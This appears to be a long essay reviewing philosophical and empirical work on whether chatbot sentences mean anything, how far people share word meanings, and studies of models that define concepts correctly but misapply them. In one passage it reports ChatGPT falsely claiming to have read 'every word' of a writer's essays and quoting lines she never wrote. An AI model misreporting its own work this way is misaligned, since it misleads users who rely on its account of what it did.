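Stone and Stojnić ask only about Claude's sentence and leave open whether Claude means anything by it. They describe the problem as three claims that cannot all be true: chatbots' sentences have meaning, a sentence has meaning only if whoever produces it intends to communicate, and chatbots have no such intentions. According to Stone and Stojnić, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the third claim and hold that ChatGPT has beliefs and desires and makes assertions. If Cappelen and Dever are right, a user and a chatbot can falsely agree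 just as two people can.

### The argument that the output is meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the first claim. To support the premise about intentions, they describe a speaker called Sita, who sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and takes her to be talking about the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. Her hearers' interpretation would make it true, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that her intention helps determine which of the two words "bat" she used. A speaker's intention similarly helps determine what "tall" means. "Malik is quite tall", said of a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall, is true if the speaker is comparing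 him with boys of his age and false if she is comparing him with people in general.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the point to all words. Sounds and marks mean nothing by themselves, and people could use the same ones in infinitely many possible languages. A community's conventions give them a meaning, but a speaker's intentions determine which conventions apply. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English. Speakers don't have to think about these intentions. Sita has separate concepts for the two kinds of bat, and she implicitly intends the animal because her concept of the animal led her to speak.

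The other premise is that language models have nothing comparable. Software selects the tokens in a model's vocabulary by their frequency, not their meaning, and training only teaches the model to predict them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that any implicit beliefs the model has are about which tokens occur together, and that any intention it has is to predict the next one. Engineers use the same kind of network on protein sequences and brain scans, and nothing in a language model's numbers indicates that they represent words.

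Part of this argument misdescribes how the models work. Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true only of the first step. As Stone and Stojnić explain, the networks behind current chatbots then use the surrounding words to compute a different vector for each occurrence of a word. "Racket" near "tennis" gets different values from "racket" near "din", so a model does have something like Sita's two concepts.

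Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that these differences still reflect only which words occur together. They argue against a proposal that chatbots pass on meaning roughly as photocopiers do by imagining a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would be identical to one trained on English. This shows that the model's internal numbers don't determine what its words mean. But Putnam's two Oscars were also alike inside, and he concluded that their words still had meanings, which depended partly on their surroundings.

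On this view, readers find chatbot output meaningful because they supply the meaning themselves. If an ant happened to trace "A bat is stuck in the window" in the sand, Sita would automatically read it as about one kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz" meaning, which a reader creates by pretending that a competent speaker produced the words. They accept that it is useful, and they cite ChatGPT for the average height of five-year-old boys. If a user asks whether any mammals can fly and the reply mentions bats, the user can learn something by taking "bat" to mean the animal. Taking it to mean sports equipment would be unhelpful, but for them it wouldn't strictly be a misunderstanding.

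A user who accepts that Madrid is the capital of Spain is then agreeing with his own reading of the reply. The same is true of the user in the earlier ten-customer example, who is told that most of the customers are "active" and takes this to mean that they bought something in the last 30 days. The assistant has no meaning of its own that could differ from the user's, so this isn't false agreement in the strict sense, but the user has still mistaken evidence about logins for evidence about purchases.

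Hattiangadi and Schoubye also mention a possible exception without developing it. They say that a chatbot's use of "tall" is indeterminate, assuming it isn't "piggy-backing on an antecedent user prompt". An assistant answering a question about active customers repeats the user's word "active". If the word keeps the user's meaning, the reply means that most of the customers bought something, which is false.

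### Words with a history

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) use externalism to defend the view that a chatbot's words can carry their ordinary meaning. Their example is Luke, a logic student who texts a friend "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Kurt Gödel proved it, and all Luke has read about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is one false sentence. Luke has still said something false about Peano, because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not have said anything about anyone.

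Luke can refer to Peano without having met him, and a chatbot may be able to refer to Madrid without having been there. The chatbot learned from texts in which people used "Madrid" to refer to the city, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough for the chatbot's use of the word to refer to the city too. The model doesn't need access to that history, but it does need to belong to the community that uses the word. They think its ordinary-looking conversation is some evidence that it belongs, but they don't claim to have proved it.

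They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through a screen that shows text and sends his messages. Most people would presumably say that Izzy can refer to Peano. The example shows that someone can refer to things without having seen or touched them. It is less helpful for deciding whether reference requires a mind, because Izzy has one.

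Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a speaker borrows a word's meaning only by intending to keep it. They cite Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, so that the name as they use it no longer refers to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated this objection and argued that any such intention must be very slight, because children use words successfully before they can say anything coherent about reference or speech communities. They leave open whether language models could have such an intention.

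If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the chatbot's word "capital" has its public meaning, which a user can get wrong. Suppose he thinks that a country's capital is its largest city. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" won't mislead him, because Madrid is also Spain's largest city. But if he reads that Canberra is the capital of Australia, he may conclude that Canberra is bigger than Sydney. The mismatch is then between what he takes the word to mean and its public meaning, as it was for Burge's patient.

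"Active" is harder because its public meaning doesn't specify purchases or logins, and businesses use it differently. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, because its training text comes from many, and that this could make the reference of its words highly indeterminate. They add that people have the same problem on a smaller scale.

### Meaning without intentions

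Stone and Stojnić reject the remaining claim, that a sentence needs a communicative intention behind it, for both people and chatbots. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by mistake. He has said something false and loses the point, although he never intended to use the word "rats". On their account, he used that word because his brain selected it from his mental store of words, and it had reached him through a chain of speakers going back to whoever coined it. A chatbot also selects its words through a process shaped by how people have used them. It doesn't have to intend to follow the conventions of English, just as a chess program makes real chess moves without intending to follow the rules.

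This account also explains the example of Sita's bat. Her brain selected the word for the animal, so what she said was false. The example therefore doesn't show that intentions are needed.

Stone and Stojnić argue that people can criticise chatbot output only if they treat it as meaningful. When the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT in 2025 whether it was really reading the essays she had sent, it said it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had never written. Anyone who calls that answer false accepts that it meant something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say instead that the output would give an ordinary reader false beliefs, which is clumsier but still identifies what was wrong.

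Words whose meaning changes with the occasion, such as pronouns, are a harder case for Stone and Stojnić. They argue that rules of discourse, not intentions, determine even what a pronoun refers to. Their example is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People find this sentence odd because its parallel structure makes "her" refer to Reagan, even though the speaker obviously meant Thatcher. If a rule can override an obvious intention, then a chatbot's pronouns may be able to refer to things without any intention behind them.

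They think conventional rules also govern how speakers settle the standards for vague words, but acknowledge that such proposals still need support. No rule of English seems to decide whether an active customer must have bought something or need only have logged in. If there is no such rule, the assistant's reply means only that most of the customers are active in some loose sense, and the user has taken it to mean more.

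On this account, a user who does so has misread a sentence, as a passenger might misread an automatic sign at a railway station. The passenger hasn't falsely agreed with the sign, but whether the user has falsely agreed with Claude depends on whether Claude asserted anything. Stone and Stojnić leave that question open.

### Unequal partners

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) describes a person and a chatbot as unequal partners in a language game, Wittgenstein's term for an activity in which words have a use. Fenoglio adopts the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's view that the receiver completes an act of communication by understanding it, whatever the sender had in mind. On this view, misunderstanding is a normal part of communication, and a person who reads Claude's reply and acts on it has taken part in real communication.

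The human and the model are unequal partners, because only the human judges whether a reply is correct, only humans are accountable for the consequences, and a reply has no standing until a human takes it up. Fenoglio draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means taking on a commitment that others can challenge. Claude takes on no such commitment when it outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", and the user decides whether the sentence counts as an answer.

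Fenoglio holds that more capable models would not change this, because what matters is having a position in a practice of mutual accountability, and no behaviour by itself can show that a system has one. Experiments on models therefore can't refute the view. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

On Fenoglio's view, a user can't reach true or false agreement with a chatbot, because the chatbot hasn't committed itself to anything. But the user can still misread its reply, because the standards for reading it correctly come from practices he shares with other people. His colleagues could tell him that "active" means "logged in within 90 days" in their reports. The mismatch is then between him and his colleagues, and he may not discover it if he never shows them the reply.

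Fenoglio's view is less useful when programs work with each other. Suppose one program passes a list of "active" customers to another, and the second sends seven vouchers, four more than the company wanted. Fenoglio says that if no person reads the exchange, it has no communicative standing, though it may have effects.

### What researchers can measure anyway

Anyone can count those vouchers without deciding whether the first program meant anything by "active". Researchers can similarly ask a model to define a word and then check which cases it applies the word to. They can ask people what probability they take "likely" to mean, or add "enthusiastic" to a model's instructions and record how its text changes. The results concern how a model uses a word and what people conclude from it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept all these results as facts about strings of text and the people who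 interpret them.

Researchers do have to interpret the output to score it, but scoring only requires that they all interpret it the same way. They can check this by having two people score the same replies separately. When a reply is a number or a list of customers, they have little room to differ.

Chalmers's test of barring a disputed word works here on "means". A researcher who writes that an assistant means "logged in within 90 days" by "active" can write instead that it applies "active" to customers who logged in within 90 days, and the count is still seven. Similarly, rather than ask whether the assistant would still assent under the user's meaning, the researcher can give it the user's definition, repeat the question and see whether its "yes" becomes "no".

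## How far people share the meanings of common words, and how models compare

The assistant counted seven customers as "active" and the user counted three, but a new colleague on the sales team might have counted five. People also differ from one another in how they use words, so a mismatch with a model deserves special attention only if it is worse in some way than the mismatches between people.

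### Penguins and politicians

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, looked for differences in what people mean by words whose meanings most would expect to share. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States through an online work platform. Half judged ten common animals, such as the finch, the penguin and the whale, and half judged ten American politicians, such as Abraham Lincoln and Elizabeth Warren. Each participant had one target, such as the finch, and saw all 36 possible pairs of the other nine animals. For each pair, the participant chose the animal more similar to a finch and guessed how many people out of 100 would make the same choice. Every pair appeared twice, which showed how consistent each person's answers were.

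People repeated their own answer 88 percent of the time. Marti and colleagues report that agreement between people averaged 50 percent, ranging from 33 to 62 percent across the words, and conclude that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree. That can't be quite right, because if a share *p* of a large group chooses the whale, two of its members match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never below one half. On questions with two answers, a match rate of 33 percent is therefore impossible, and an average of 50 percent would require an even split on every question, but nearly everyone agreed on some. The 50 percent is probably on another scale, so it may not be comparable with the 88 percent.

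The main analysis sorts the people who judged the same animal into groups that answer alike, instead of using the 50 percent figure. It doesn't fix the number of groups in advance. The method is called a Chinese restaurant process, after an imaginary restaurant in which each table is a group and new diners tend to join busy tables. Before anyone looks at the answers, the hundredth diner has one chance in a hundred of starting a new table, and otherwise joins an existing table with a probability proportional to the number of people sitting there. This favours a small number of tables, but the answers can push the number up, because a table of people who disagree predicts their answers badly. A program moves people between tables many times to find the arrangements that best balance having few tables against predicting the answers well.

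Marti and colleagues assumed that two people in the same group would give the same answer to 88 percent of questions, which is how often one person repeats her own answer. With about 100 people per word, they found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. Because most of those groups could have been tiny, the chance that two random people belong to the same group is a more useful measure. It ranged from 14 to 70 percent for the animals and from 13 to 33 percent for the politicians.

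Marti and colleagues used a method from ecology to estimate how many groups they had missed. If many species turn up only once in a net, the net has probably missed others. The simplest version of the method estimates the number of missed species by squaring the number seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice. If four of ten groups had one member and two had two members, the estimate would be about four missed groups. Using a refined version, they estimated that the whole population has roughly 5 to 50 groups per word.

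Participants were poor at judging how many others agreed with them. They guessed that about two thirds would, whether the actual share was close to zero or as high as about 80 percent. Their guesses rose only when agreement was nearly universal. Guessed and actual agreement did have a rank correlation of 0.45, but people in a very small minority usually thought they were in the majority. This finding holds whatever the similarity judgments measure, and it helps explain why false agreement lasts.

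In a second experiment, sixteen people listed adjectives for the same animals and politicians, and 1,000 others answered yes or no to questions such as "Is a finch smart?" Each of the 1,000 judged 105 adjectives for two animals or two politicians, answering every question twice, and their two answers matched 86 percent of the time. The same sorting method found 6 to 11 groups per animal and 6 to 16 per politician. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers and that Donald Trump is rich, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful and whether Trump is interesting.

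### Whether they mean different things by "penguin"

Suppose one zoo visitor thinks a penguin is more like a chicken than a seal because penguins and chickens are birds, while another thinks it is more like a seal because both swim in cold water. Asked to point out the penguins, they will still point at the same animals. "Penguin" has the same extension for both visitors, meaning it applies to the same animals, so neither will mislead the other by saying there are six penguins in the pool.

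Marti and colleagues accept that a similarity judgment depends on the respect in which people compare things. They argue only that different judgments reveal some underlying difference, which their method can't identify. People might have different beliefs about penguins, for example, and on Burge's view they would still share the concept. The psychologist James Hampton similarly allows that such tasks may measure people's *conceptions* of a concept and not the concept. Marti and colleagues also point out that the disagreement in the second experiment may come from the adjective. Two people who know the same things about seals can have different standards for "graceful".

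*Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication* (Duan and Lupyan, 2023) partly explains the groups. Some people mostly compared animals by biological class, while others gave class much less weight and paid slightly more attention to things like habitat. People who favoured class for animals also tended to favour it for objects, matching a train with a motorcycle rather than a platform. The correlation was only 0.33, but it suggests that some of the variation comes from a general habit of comparing things and has little to do with particular words such as "penguin". When Duan and Lupyan paired people for a task in which one had to direct the other to the right item, pairs with different habits succeeded less often.

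Differences in what people associate with a word may not change how they apply it. Hampton and Passanisi (2016), in *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, asked people which properties matter to a category and how well examples fit it. Each person was fairly consistent on both tasks, but across five samples, people who resembled each other on one did not tend to resemble each other on the other. If the properties determined the fit, two people who stressed the same features of sports should also have agreed on how well rifle shooting and bridge fit that category. Later studies did find a connection between the two kinds of judgment under certain conditions.

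A better test of extension is to ask people directly whether a word applies. In *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019) asked 104 people whether a 17-year-old is an adult or a child, whether dusk is day or night, and whether it is justice when someone steals a thief's stolen property. They found about five groups per word, for both everyday nouns and political terms, and again most people overestimated how many others would agree with them. But they deliberately wrote borderline cases, which most conversations don't involve, so their result is close to the maximum disagreement for these words.

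Sometimes the borderline cases matter. Duan and Lupyan cite a study by Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad of how people interpreted a question in an American tobacco survey, "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?" About half the respondents had counted only puffs they inhaled. Twenty-three percent had counted only cigarettes they finished, while 54 percent had counted any cigarette they puffed even once. The survey could therefore have recorded the same "yes" from two people with quite different smoking histories. Across 37 concepts that the researchers studied in this way, only 51 percent of respondents chose the most popular interpretation.

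Professional training can separate people further. Scientific American's *People Have Very Different Understandings of Even the Simplest Words* describes workshops in which the neuroscientist Kris De Meyer asked climate scientists and economists what a "conservative risk estimate" is. The scientists took it to mean erring on the side of the least dramatic outcome, while the economists took it to mean something closer to the worst case. When De Meyer plotted their answers to this and a question about whether risk is quantifiable, the two professions' answers didn't overlap. If both accept that a flood forecast is conservative, the economist may think that the real damage will be smaller, while the scientist fears that it will be larger. De Meyer gave people coloured lenses to remind them whose sense of "risk" was being used, but after two hours they had forgotten.

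### Getting along without shared concepts

Most conversations go well enough despite this variation. In *Avoiding Conflict*, Kabbach and Herbelot (2021) argue that speakers don't need to share concepts, as long as their concepts don't conflict in the conversation at hand. They adapt an example in which one person has only met dogs the size of a chihuahua and another only dogs at least as big as a German shepherd. One of them, who has just got a dog from a shelter, asks whether the other likes dogs. The other has one at home. They picture very different animals but understand each other perfectly well.

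Kabbach and Herbelot also simulated pairs of speakers. Each speaker was a program that had counted which words occur near each other in its own collection of texts and compressed the counts into thousands of numerical dimensions. The researchers could match two programs well using dimensions that closely resembled each other, and fairly well using dimensions with almost nothing in common. The match was worst when the dimensions were only moderately similar. Kabbach and Herbelot treat the unrelated dimensions as a model of concepts that differ without conflicting. However, the effect almost disappeared when they restricted both programs from the start to words found in both collections. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that minds work this way, so the example of the dogs is more persuasive than the simulation.

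But the two pictures conflict if the owner of the chihuahua offers to look after the other dog in a small flat for a weekend, as the two senses of "active" did over the vouchers. So differences like those Marti and colleagues measured show that false agreement is possible with common words, but not how often it happens.

### What comes to mind for a model

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, gave the animal and politician task to small open language models and tried to make each one answer like a population of different people. Although the models were trained on the writing of many people, most of these simulated populations varied less than the human one, and they generally varied no more over politicians than over animals. Models that developers had further trained on human or AI preferences usually gave the most uniform answers. All the models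 tested were much smaller than today's assistants.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. ("Grounding" here means tying words to experience.) They repeated two experiments in which people had listed what a word brings to mind. In the first, ten people had named four things for each abstract noun. The instructions gave the example "sympathy", with the answers "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". Each model did the same task ten times for each of 293 nouns.

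Another model then sorted the answers into things people perceive or do with their bodies ("hug"), relations between people ("friends"), inner states such as emotions ("joy"), and verbal associations ("sun"). Two of the researchers checked the sorting by hand for three models, and the check made almost no difference to the results. Inner states made up 32.5 percent of people's answers and 13.5 percent of GPT-5.4's, while verbal associations made up 26 percent of people's answers and 44.7 percent of GPT-5.4's. The other models also gave fewer inner states and more verbal associations than people did.

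The researchers next tested whether the words that draw many emotional answers from people also draw many from a model, and did the same for the other categories. They measured this with a correlation, which is 1 if the two patterns match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The second experiment used different words and categories and required five clues for each word. In a third, people and models rated nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 scales, such as how strongly they relate a word to emotion or colour.

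| Task | Best model compared with people's average | Two panels of people compared |
|---|---|---|
| Listing, 293 abstract nouns | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Listing, 235 abstract words | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Listing, 119 concrete words | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Rating, 751 nouns | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The last column makes people look more alike than they are because it compares panel averages, and averaging removes most individual differences. In the second experiment, a typical word had about 30 respondents. Applying the standard formula for pooling raters in reverse to the panel correlation of 0.92 gives a correlation of roughly 0.29 between two individuals, and 0.52 between one individual and the panel. For the first experiment, the same method gives about 0.88 between an individual and the panel, although Chlapanis and colleagues had to estimate that experiment's ceiling from published averages. The true figure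 for one person is therefore uncertain, but both estimates are above the best model's score. A single person's list seems to be closer than any model's to what people in general think of, but by a smaller margin than the gap between 0.37 and 0.92 suggests.

Some of the gap in the first experiment may come from translation, because the people responded to German nouns and the models to English ones. The second experiment needed no translation and gave a similar result. Neither longer lists nor larger models closed the gap. Telling models to write the first things an ordinary person would think of raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.27 to 0.34 but hardly changed GPT-5.4's. Even for concrete words, the best model was far below the human ceiling, although Chlapanis and colleagues describe the gap as specific to abstract concepts.

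The ratings are the strongest reason not to conclude that models misunderstand these words. On 93 nouns that appeared in both the rating task and the first listing task, models reached on average 78 percent of the human ceiling when they rated the words and 32 percent when they listed associations. A model that seldom mentions feelings when listing associations for a word can still judge, when asked, that the word has a lot to do with feelings. And a list of associations, like a judgment about penguins, doesn't show which things someone would apply the word to. One person may think of courts on hearing "justice" and another of anger, yet they could still agree on whether each verdict is just.

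### When a mismatch with a model matters more

The human results show considerable disagreement between people about what common words mean. A user who disagrees with an assistant about which cigarettes count as smoked might also have disagreed with a colleague. A mismatch with a model matters most where it is larger than the usual mismatch between people, or harder to notice. The listing experiments suggest that it can be larger, but they tested associations, and differences in associations often do no harm. Words such as "likely" allow a more direct comparison, because people and models can both attach a number to them.

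People are poor at noticing when they mean different things by a word, and in meetings they often don't mention it when they do notice. But colleagues work together for months, and an economist who has once misunderstood a scientist's use of "conservative" can ask next time. Asking a second model instead of a colleague may not help much, since Chlapanis and colleagues found that models' lists for abstract words resembled each other much more than they resembled people's. Experience with a model may also carry over less well from one task to another than experience with a colleague. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) reports that the relations between people's concepts stayed much the same across three methods of measuring them, while those of a single model changed more with the task. The models it tested are now old, but if newer ones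 behave the same way, a user who has seen an assistant explain a word correctly can't be sure that it will apply the word the same way.

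## Models that define a concept correctly and misapply it

OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Researchers then gave it a four-line poem whose first line ended in "out" and asked it to supply the last word of the third line so that the poem would follow the scheme. GPT-4o chose "soft", but when they asked whether the two words rhyme, it said no. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call such a failure a potemkin, after the sham villages of that name. The explanation looks like understanding, but the model can't reliably use the concept as someone who understood it could.

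### Why a definition is good evidence about a person

A teacher who hears a student define a haiku as three lines of five, seven and five syllables will usually assume that the student can recognise one. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, regular ways. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will make that mistake both in the definition and in every haiku they write. Examiners rely on this regularity when they test a whole subject with a few dozen questions.

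Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that assigns each relevant piece of text a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that only *f*\*, of all the interpretations people actually have, gets entirely right. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation matches *f*\* on the keystone but differs from it elsewhere.

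Suppose a test has ten poems, which can be sorted into haiku and other poems in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways. If people only ever sort them correctly, by the mistaken 5-8-5 rule, or by accepting anything with three lines, then a single 5-8-5 poem is a keystone, because only people who understand haiku will reject it. But if a model might sort the poems in any of the 1,024 ways, 512 possibilities remain after it rejects that poem. A test designed for people is therefore a valid test of a model only if the model's misunderstandings are like theirs.

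### Thirty-two concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues measured how often models fail in this way by testing seven of them on twelve literary techniques, nine concepts from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and eleven psychological biases. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Developers have since replaced all of them with much stronger models.

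Each model first defined each concept, and the researchers themselves graded the definitions. The model then had to use the concept in three ways. In classification, it judged whether an example was an instance of the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme, which has similar but not identical sounds. In generation, it wrote an example under extra constraints, such as a passage about friendship that used dialogue and included the word "gravity". In editing, it changed or completed an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance of the concept.

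The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. When the definition was correct, the reported failure rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The researchers doubled the share of wrong classifications so that a rate of 1 would mean chance, since guessing on yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27.5 percent of the classifications were wrong. The generation and editing rates are not doubled. (The conference version prints 0.44 as the overall classification rate, but the seven models' rates in the same table average 0.55.)

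The averages hide large differences between the subjects. Averaging the seven models' results in each subject, and undoing the doubling, gives these shares of wrong answers:

| Subject | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Some of these failures may have little to do with the concept. In game theory, a model might have to invent a game in which one player's best strategy is to choose an action with an exact probability and every payoff in the table is different. A model that gets the algebra wrong could still know what an equilibrium is. Each model was also given only nine such tasks, so two models' failure rates of 100 percent are based on very few answers.

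Classification of biases has a different weakness, which is that the correct answers came from a majority vote. Models read posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and decided whether the writer showed a bias such as "naive cynicism", the assumption that other people's motives are selfish. Three psychologists labelled each post, so a model could be marked wrong for agreeing with one of them against the other two. The classifications of poems and games are better evidence, and the models got about a quarter of those wrong.

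### Models that contradict themselves

A model that misapplies a term might be following a rule of its own, as the assistant did with "active", or it might have no stable rule. To distinguish these cases, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five instances and five non-instances of each of the 32 concepts. In separate queries, they then showed each model its own examples and asked whether each was an instance of the concept.

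With the doubling again removed, the models contradicted themselves in about 11 percent of cases. The rate was 32 percent for GPT-4o and about 31 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 1.5 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. A private but consistent definition therefore can't fully explain why models misapply concepts, at least in GPT-4o's case.

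A model may contradict itself this way even when its concept is stable. A person may write a line that doesn't scan and see the problem on rereading. GPT-4o could recognize that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme, but may not have checked its choice before giving it. That would also help explain why DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which write out their reasoning first, contradicted themselves so rarely.

If an assistant always uses "active" to mean "logged in within 90 days", the user can discover the rule and correct it. But when the rule changes between requests, the user has no consistent meaning to discover, and one answer that matches the user's meaning is little evidence that the next will.

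Mancoridis and colleagues also devised an automated procedure for any subject. They took questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. When a model answered one correctly, they had it write five related questions, answer them, and grade its own answers. They also had it insert a subtle error into an answer to see whether it would mark the altered version as wrong. The model's grade differed from the expected one about 31 percent of the time (0.62 in the doubled form).

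In the researchers' illustration, a Claude model correctly identified second cousins in an exam question. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and answered that they were third cousins. The answer was right, because great-grandchildren of brothers are third cousins, but the model rejected it when grading. The researchers count such cases because either the answer or the grade must be wrong. They call the rate a lower bound because the procedure misses cases in which a model gives a wrong answer and then approves it.

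The mismatch rate is a lower bound on errors, but not necessarily on misunderstood concepts. A badly worded question or an arithmetic mistake can also produce a mismatch, and the grader had instructions to accept an answer only if all of its reasoning was correct. o3-mini hardly ever contradicted itself about its own examples but had a mismatch rate of 33 percent here, which suggests that the two tests measure different things.

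### Whether people do the same

Mancoridis and colleagues had economics students write examples and psychologists supply labels, but they did not ask anyone to define the 32 concepts and then take the same tests as the models. They considered the objection that people might fail too, and replied with selected model mistakes that they thought no one who understood the concept would make. These mistakes show that some of the models' errors are strange, but not how often people would fail the same tests.

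A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, attacks the assumption behind the comparison. Students often memorise a definition for an exam without being able to apply it, and plenty of people can give examples of something they couldn't define. The post's author still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. (The post halves all three failure rates, although only the one for classification had been doubled, so its figures for generation and editing are too low.)

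The closest comparison with people comes from a simpler task. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked 173 people and five models what share of an object's pixels must be a certain colour before the object counts as that colour. They also asked both groups to name the colour of objects in line drawings that were coloured in to different degrees. The drawings included familiar things in their usual colour (such as a red ant), familiar things in an unusual colour (such as a blue strawberry), and plain shapes.

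GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60 percent of cases involving familiar objects in their usual colours. In one case, it set the threshold at 50 percent, described the apple as "predominantly white", and still called it red. Four of the five models named the usual colour for 15 to 25 percent of familiar objects that had no colour in them, while Claude Opus 4.6 and the human participants never did this. On plain shapes, the models' answers were much like people's.

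People didn't follow their stated rules exactly either. Those who gave a rule before seeing the drawings set the threshold at 60 percent on average but switched to the colour word at about 33 percent. Those who gave a rule afterwards said 52 percent and switched at about 26 percent. Nemitz and colleagues still regard people as faithful to their rules, because people are known to overestimate how much of a picture is coloured, and a drawing that is one-third red may look more than half red to them. The models, by contrast, estimated the coloured area accurately and then contradicted their own reasoning.

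That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't help a listener who takes the stated rule literally. Someone who says that an apple must be 60 percent red to count as "red", and then calls one that is 40 percent red "red", has misdescribed how they use the word. The result counts against treating a person's definition as proof of how they will classify cases. It also supports part of the original argument, because the human error ran in the same direction in both groups and was much the same for ants, strawberries and pentagons, so a listener who knew about it could allow for it. To allow for the models' errors, the listener would have to know which objects the model associates with which colours.

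### Newer models

Later tests suggest that the gap has narrowed in places but remains. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts from medicine, finance and other fields. Each model produced something with a specified property and then judged whether it had that property. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they judged their own examples of a concept and 0.67 when they judged their own non-examples. If both were yes-or-no judgments, the models contradicted themselves about 5 percent of the time on examples and 16 percent on non-examples. These rates average close to the 11 percent in the earlier study, but the two studies used different concepts, so comparing them is a poor way to measure progress.

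A model can also be consistent and wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models tended to repeat more medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. A model that always applies a term in the same wrong sense will pass every test of consistency. In a conversation, it could also produce lasting false agreement, since its later answers would not contradict its earlier ones.

Other recent work finds similar gaps in tasks that don't begin with a definition. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models identify what a character in a story knows with how well they use that knowledge to predict or judge behaviour. On one benchmark, models scored 21 to 72 percentage points lower on the second task than on the first, with one Llama model dropping from 99.4 percent to 27.5 percent. Extra help in the prompt closed part of the gap. *KLEAR*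 (2026), a Korean test from November, has sets of questions that require the same knowledge but make it progressively harder to apply. None of the eight models tested did better at the hardest level than at the one below. Supplying the necessary knowledge fixed most errors at the middle level, but accuracy at the hardest level was still only 63 to 94 percent.

*CORE* (2025) reports that when a model failed a mathematics exercise and was then asked to explain the concept behind it, the explanation was usually correct and complete. GPT-4o, for instance, could restate a theorem about the roots of polynomials that it had failed to use properly. Asking for a definition after a mistake may therefore not reveal what went wrong. Because models were asked for these explanations only after failures, the results can't show how often a model that knows a definition misapplies it.

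### Judging a definition that someone else wrote

A user may offer a definition and ask a language model whether it is right. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold tested models on this task in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (July 2026), using 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software vocabulary. They made an altered version of each definition by deleting a phrase or replacing words with related ones. For example, the standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable that sets the structure of a neural network and how it is trained, and the altered version left out the mention of a neural network. The models had to judge each definition correct or incorrect and explain why.

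Ejaz and colleagues expected the models to accept almost all the correct definitions and to miss many of the alterations. Five of the six did nearly the opposite:

| Model | Correct definitions accepted | Altered definitions rejected | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75% | 63% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 94% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33% | 96% | 65% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 33% | 90% | 61% |
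| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 92% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16% | 96% | 56% |

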